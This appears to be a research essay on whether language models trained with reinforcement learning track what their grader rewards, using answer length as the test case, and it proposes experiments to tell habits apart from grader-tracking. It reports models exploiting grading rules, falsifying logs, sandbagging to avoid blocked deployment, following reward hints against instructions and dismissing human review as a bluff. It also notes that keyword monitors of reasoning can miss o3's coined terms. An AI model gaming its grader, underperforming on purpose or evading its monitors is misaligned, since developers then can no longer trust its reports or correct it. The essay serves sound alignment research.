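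Documents can also change behaviour without going through a belief about a grader. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking by the company's assistant, Claude, but contained no demonstrations of it. Models that had read that Claude often exploits its rewards became more likely to do so themselves. They may have adopted the character the documents described. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping AI behaviour out of their documents. An experiment on length would have to do the same, because a model that reads that assistants write at length might do so for that reason alone.

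Documents can also fail to have the intended effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Jose and Stastny (2026) that documents framing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

### Prompts that state an exploitable grading rule

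Each prompt in *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) states how the grader will score the answer, and the rule is easy to exploit. Khursheed and colleagues give the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4.1, on more than a thousand answers that exploited such rules.

When these models could choose their grader, they preferred less knowledgeable ones. A model that had only learned to repeat keywords would have no reason to prefer one grader to another, so the models seem to have represented some graders as easier to satisfy than others. However, the fine-tuning may have taught them to act like someone who cheats, and such a person would choose a less knowledgeable grader. The preference also doesn't show that the models think about their grader while writing an ordinary answer.

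The tasks themselves are weaker evidence than the choice of grader, since a model could read a stated scoring rule as an instruction.

Khursheed and colleagues used the same tasks to test whether exploits learned elsewhere carry over. They trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments. Its rate of exploitation rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming problems with impossible tests, but only slightly on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. The model already exploited the latter tasks often, so the rate had less room to rise, but a strong general tendency to satisfy graders should still have produced a clearer increase.

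They also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions exploited the stated grading rules less often than the original, even after the coding training had taught them to exploit programming tests. All of the models could read the grading rule, so the differences must come from how they used it. A policy may therefore represent its grader accurately without acting on that information.

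### A test for answer length

No one appears to have published the contrastive experiment with answer length as the feature. It would train models as Singhal and colleagues did and measure them as Højmark and colleagues did, which would test the three explanations more directly than any existing length study.

The researchers would start with a supervised model and train a reward model on preference data that gives it a clear length bias within prompts. They would use PPO to train a policy against this reward model, keeping a copy of the supervised model for comparison. They would then fine-tune each model twice, once on each of two sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the reward model that trained and still scores the assistant gives higher scores to long answers, while users prefer short ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents should refer to the original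 reward model because, as Carlsmith points out, a policy might keep aiming at the process that trained it rather than at a newer one.

All four copies would answer the same questions, which would not mention length or scoring and would allow a complete answer of either 50 or 300 words. Since length has no natural yes-or-no form, the gap is easier to measure as a difference in the logarithm of length:

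$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \ell(G_{\text{long}}, U_{\text{short}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \ell(G_{\text{short}}, U_{\text{long}})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a copy's answer to question $x$, and $G$ and $U$ stand for what the copy believes its grader and its users prefer. $e^\Delta$ is a ratio of typical lengths, and a ratio of 1 means the beliefs made no difference.

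The table shows what each explanation predicts, using invented lengths in tokens.

| Policy | Believes grader prefers long, users short | Believes grader prefers short, users long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| After RLHF: fixed length habit | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| After RLHF: cue-dependent habit | 300 where the cue is present, 100 elsewhere | The same | 1.0 |
| After RLHF: grader-tracking | 200 | 60 | 3.3 |
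| After RLHF: both habit and grader-tracking | 200 | 130 | 1.5 |

The last row is important because existing experiments cannot identify a mixture. In the toy policy, the average log-odds of the two copies is $h$, the habit, and half their difference is $w - u$, the grader's influence on the policy minus the users' influence. Here, the average length would measure the habit, and the ratio of lengths would measure the grader's extra influence. If RLHF doubled the average length but left the ratio at 1, it would have taught the policy to write more without making it more responsive to its grader than to its users.

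A policy that tracks its grader could still produce a ratio of 1 if RLHF had made it more responsive to the grader and to users by the same amount. The researchers should therefore include a third party whose wishes the policy has little reason to follow, such as a fictional archive that stores transcripts and wants them short. A policy that tracks its grader should respond more to the grader's wishes than to the archive's, even if it responds equally to the grader's and users' wishes.

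Three comparison models would make the results easier to interpret:

- A model that learned to write equally long answers by imitating long examples would have a length habit with no grader behind it. If its ratio also rose, the reason might be that longer answers are easier to shorten.
- A policy trained with PPO against a reward model without a length bias would show whether RLHF makes a policy more responsive to graders even when length brings no reward.
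- A model deliberately trained to please its grader should have a ratio well above 1. If it doesn't, the documents have failed and a ratio of 1 elsewhere means nothing.

The last of these is essential. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may also have learned too little about reward models to connect the documents with its own answers, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a larger, newer model.

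Length raises some problems that coding style does not. Højmark and colleagues found that document training sometimes leaves a model unable to end its answer, and they discarded the garbled output. In a study of length, such failures would distort the main measurement, and discarding them could too. The researchers would need to check that failures are equally common in both copies and report the results with and without them. The two sets of documents should also be equally long, in case the models pick up length from them.

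Another problem is that the preference of reward models for long answers, unlike a preference for single or double quotation marks, is real and has been discussed widely since 2023. A recent model may therefore not believe documents in which its reward model prefers short answers, and may keep writing at length. Asking the model what its grader prefers would catch some of these cases but probably not all, since Højmark and colleagues' models often answered such questions correctly but failed to use the information on a task.

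The experiment doesn't need many answers. If the logarithm of answer length has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each copy, 500 questions would give a 95% margin of error of about 6% on the ratio. Differences between fine-tuning runs would probably matter more, so using several independently written sets of documents would help more than adding thousands of questions.

The theoretical arguments give reason to expect a ratio close to 1 and a much higher average length for a small chat policy trained against a single reward model. If the ratio rose clearly during RLHF, and rose less in the policy whose reward model had no length bias, the result would be hard to explain as a habit. It would mean the policy wrote long answers at least partly because of what it believed about its grader.

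## What models write and represent about their graders

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and this text sometimes discusses how a grader will score the answer. The policies in the early length experiments wrote no such text, so researchers could not search it for mentions of a grader. Researchers can also look for a representation of the grader in a model's internal activity, whether or not the model mentions one. Both methods can reveal that a model represents a grader, but neither shows by itself that this representation affects its behavior.

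### Metagaming during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3's chains of thought through part of its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly discussed how its work would be rewarded, graded or monitored. The researchers call this metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes.

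One of their tests, Log Falsification, gives the model a reason to falsify measurements that exceed a limit. A late checkpoint wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability" and that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. In another test, the model had to make an impossible software fix and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

An automated monitor read the chains of thought and flagged metagaming. Simple keyword searches would have missed much of it, because o3 developed its own vocabulary. Over training, it used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often and increasingly applied them to oversight outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found this only through extensive manual review, and an automated monitor could well miss other such terms.

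The share of samples with metagaming rose on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has some reason not to, and on capability tests, which were difficult engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. More recent training runs have shown the same trend, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied only o3 in depth.

A narrower measure, alignment-evaluation awareness, counts only samples in which the model says it seems to be in a test of its alignment. The share of these samples rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, although the run didn't train the model on any alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on the capability tests. Almost all of these samples also counted as metagaming, and the few exceptions look like mistakes by the monitor.

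Metagaming is the broader category because the model doesn't have to decide whether it is in training, in a test or in use. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor could catch a violation is metagaming in any of these settings. The model can also misjudge its grader, for instance by correctly recognising an alignment test but concluding that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction. Metagaming is therefore closer to grader-tracking, which depends on what the model believes will earn approval rather than on whether it can spot a test.

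When asked to tell real tasks from tests, the model did not improve significantly over the same period. The researchers suggest that training may have changed how readily the model thinks about being tested, not how well it can recognise a test.

#### Longer reasoning as an explanation

Length could distort these figures too, since a longer chain of thought has more room to mention graders. If o3 reasoned longer later in training, metagaming would have become more common even if the model's tendency to reason about its grader hadn't changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this on Log Falsification, where the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. The share of samples with metagaming still rose steadily, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase there.

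Another control varied the model's incentives in a question-answering test. In one version, the prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. A fixed reaction to the word "evaluation" would have produced an increase in both.

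More reasoning about graders did not always change what the model did. In a test where the model could misreport its earlier survey answers to a safety board, it considered more and more possibilities for what might be rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Late in training, though, the model more often searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there.

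During this period, o3 wrote more and more about its graders, but successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. In the length experiments, by contrast, policies trained on WebGPT exploited their reward model without showing any sign of representing it.

### Safety training and deployment

OpenAI's later training did not remove metagaming. The table compares the last capabilities-focused checkpoint with the released o3.

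| Test | Samples with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal), where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The fall on Log Falsification may mean that the released model learned to be honest for the reasons its developers intended. It may also mean that the model learned that this kind of test rewards honesty, and stopped writing the calculation down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these explanations. They point out that a model that relies on guesses about its grader can get through safety training just by revising those guesses. In the toy policy, this would change the belief $g$ but not its weight $w$.

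Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models and one is per conversation while the other is per turn. Both exclude metagaming that the monitor missed or the model didn't write down.

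Even so, written reasoning about graders in three turns out of ten thousand is far too rare to explain a general tendency to give long chat answers. One of the researchers has also said that the late checkpoint hardly ever discussed oversight in very simple coding tasks or when answering single questions in a chat. Both are closer than the alignment tests to the prompts on which researchers first measured length bias.

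### When a reward hint contradicts an instruction

The alignment tests are complicated stories, and a model may have many reasons for its behavior in them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict to a choice between odd and even numbers. In a version that Højmark and colleagues describe, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should follow the grader and answered 4.

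The main measure is the gaming rate, or how often the model follows the hint instead of the instruction. The researchers compared an early checkpoint, a late one and the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but the late checkpoint always had the highest.

A model might follow the hint just because it is conspicuous and seems to be there for a reason. To test this, the researchers renamed the field. The model didn't pursue a high value when the field had a negative name such as "cost" or "loss", but over training it increasingly pursued a high "score" or "grade". The researchers also wrote the hint in an esoteric programming language that is extremely hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it step by step in its chain of thought and then followed it.

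The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. Telling it that some percentage of answers would be audited had a limited effect, even when the percentage was close to 100. When told that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes wrote that this was a bluff and that "there is no actual human review".

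In the earlier experiments with stated grading rules, a model could have read the rule as an instruction. That is less plausible here because the prompt also tells the model not to follow the hint. The model could still have learned a cue-dependent habit, such as "if a field is called score, make it high". But a habit that covers paraphrases, related names and a hint in code is hard to distinguish from a belief about what the grader rewards, at least when the information is in the prompt.

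The increase between checkpoints is in some tension with Højmark and colleagues' results. When they stated the preferences of graders and other authorities in the prompt, the late checkpoint favoured the grader no more than the early one did. Perhaps the model finds a stray metadata field more credible than an explicit statement because the field looks like an accidental leak. The toy environment's developers warn that its results are hard to interpret because the model repeatedly considers almost every plausible reading of the prompt.

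One reader of the post argued that only a model that cares about reward on the current task would take such obvious bait, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid revealing that it was misaligned. One of the researchers replied that such a model might expect no serious consequences from a trivial hack, and might have adopted reward-seeking as a rule of thumb that worked well in training. The two agreed that the released o3's lower rate didn't show whether safety training had removed the tendency or partly hidden it. Their disagreement matters little to the question of whether the model tracks its grader, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives.

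A version of this test for length would be easy to build. The user would ask for a thorough explanation, and the prompt would include a stray field showing that answers under 50 words score higher. A policy with only a fixed length habit would ignore the field. Short answers would show that the model can use information about a grader to decide how much to write, but not that it did so during RLHF, when prompts contained no such field.

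### Whether researchers read too much into the transcripts

Metagaming depends on a boundary between the story of a task and what lies outside it. A critic on an online forum argues that this boundary exists only in the prompt writer's mind. Suppose two developers send a model the same request for a program. One plans to run hidden tests and wants the model to consider what they might check. The other has no tests in mind and is disturbed when the model starts to speculate about them. The same reasoning is diligence to the first developer and metagaming to the second, and the model has no way to distinguish the two cases.

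The critic's main example is a transcript in which o3 answers a question from a published test of situational awareness. The model has to say whether a piece of text is part of a process that developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. In the transcript, o3 tries at length to recall the dataset and guess what its designers meant. This seems reasonable, since the question is ambiguous and is itself about oversight.

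One of the researchers replied that they included this transcript because it was messy, to show that such reasoning is often neither clearly aligned nor clearly misaligned. Other examples are less ambiguous, such as when the model considers monitors or scoring systems that the task never mentions. The researcher accepted that the concept is crude, and the original article already says that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

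The objection casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the trend. Whether 62.1% is the right figure for the impossible coding task depends on what the monitor counts as writing about graders. But the prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so the prompt writer's intentions can't explain why the model wrote about graders more often later in training.

Both sides agree that it is hard to tell from a transcript why the model acted as it did. The late checkpoint's reasoning is long and circular, and supports several incompatible explanations. Højmark and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor measure of reward-seeking for this reason, and because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. A transcript is therefore better evidence of what the model considered than of what caused its answer.

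#### Reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward

The same critic distinguishes reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward, which is close to the distinction between habits and grader-tracking. The critic counts many stylistic quirks of recent models as reflexes because they persist even after a user explains that they are annoying and the model agrees.

Habitual padding would look just like this. The persistence of a quirk is some evidence for a habit, but it isn't decisive, since a policy that tracked its grader might keep the quirk because it believes the grader likes it, whatever the user says. Such a policy would have to believe that its grader is rather crude and rewards a turn of phrase even in a conversation where the user has complained about it. A policy that expected its grader to read the complaint should stop using the phrase.

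One of the researchers replied that the grader gap is evidence that models adapt to what they believe their grader wants. The critic accepts this, but the two still disagree about how far the finding extends beyond tasks that look like graded exercises, for example to ordinary chat.

### Grader awareness inside the model

Internal measurements can detect thoughts about a grader that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic calls these thoughts grader awareness. It looked for unwritten grader awareness in the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview and continued with its next models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads internal activity detected it in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, which appeared to have only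 modest effects on behaviour.

The 5% figure is a rough estimate. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of the episodes without grader awareness, about two in every five detections would be false. The monitor could also have missed many real cases. The figure also comes from training, when a grader was scoring the model, so awareness of one was accurate and may not have affected the answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying weights, reports more detailed measurements of grader awareness. This awareness increased during training, varied between groups of coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues add that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

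Some of the evidence that grader awareness affects behaviour comes from steering, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. This is closer to length bias than anything in the o3 transcripts, because communication includes stylistic choices that a policy might make to please a judge.

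However, suppressing a pattern may also disturb other concepts that share it, and that disturbance could cause a change in style. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered o3 along the difference between evaluation and deployment, its actions became more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others. In some cases, steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that this distinction was probably the wrong concept for that model. It would be useful to compare any change in style with the effect of suppressing an unrelated pattern of equal strength.

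#### Probing for the reward

Researchers could also record a policy's internal activity partway through each answer and train a probe on it to predict the score the reward model will give. If the probe succeeds, one might conclude that the policy has learned to represent the feedback it was trained on.

If the reward is length-biased, a probe that predicts it from the policy's activations is not enough to conclude that the policy represents its grader. Suppose the reward model gives 0.005 points per token and ignores everything else, so a 400-token answer earns one point more than a 200-token answer. If the activations contain information about how long the answer will be, as they probably must for the policy to organise an explanation, the probe can convert that into an accurate prediction of the reward. It would do so just as well for a policy that had a fixed length habit and represented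 nothing about a grader. The probe might even work on the supervised model, before any RLHF.

A better experiment would use two policies from the same supervised model, one trained on a reward for long answers and the other on a reward for short ones. Researchers would first use text unrelated to length to find the internal pattern that represents a grader's approval. If the policies connect approval with length, the pattern should be stronger when the first policy is about to write a long answer and when the second is about to write a short one. If each policy has only a habit of writing long or short answers, the pattern should be unrelated to length in both. A positive result would still need a steering test, because a policy could represent approval without using it to decide how much to write.

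### What would connect these findings to length

The models that write about their graders learned from different rewards than the models that became wordy in 2023. The o3 run trained the model mainly to complete difficult tasks, and Anthropic's clearest measurements come from coding environments. A model gains more from tracking its graders when they vary like this than when it has a single reward model.

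Growing grader awareness in the newer models is therefore weak evidence about the older ones. A link between them would require evidence that beliefs about a grader affect the length of chat answers, and researchers could look for it in several ways:

- They could train a reasoning model against a length-biased reward model and search its chains of thought for remarks such as "the grader will want more detail". By deleting the remark and letting the model continue, they could test whether it had made the answer longer.
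- They could suppress grader awareness during ordinary chat. Answers should become shorter if the model was padding them for a grader, and should stay short of any change if length is only a habit.
- They could measure length and grader awareness at many points during RLHF. If answers grew long well before grader awareness appeared, the initial growth could not have depended on it.

Neither the metagaming study nor the toy environment measures the length of final answers. The study does control for the length of the reasoning, but this shows only that longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming. Anthropic's steering result comes closest to linking grader awareness with answer length, since it connects that awareness with style, but it comes from coding environments and a far more capable model than those in the early length experiments.

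The experiments had other aims, so their failure to show a link is not strong evidence against one. Researchers can't get transcripts from the 2023 policies, but they could still examine the models' internals. Llama-7B is an open model, so they could repeat the original training and save checkpoints. They could then test whether an internal pattern associated with graders becomes active as answers grow longer, and whether suppressing it shortens the answers.
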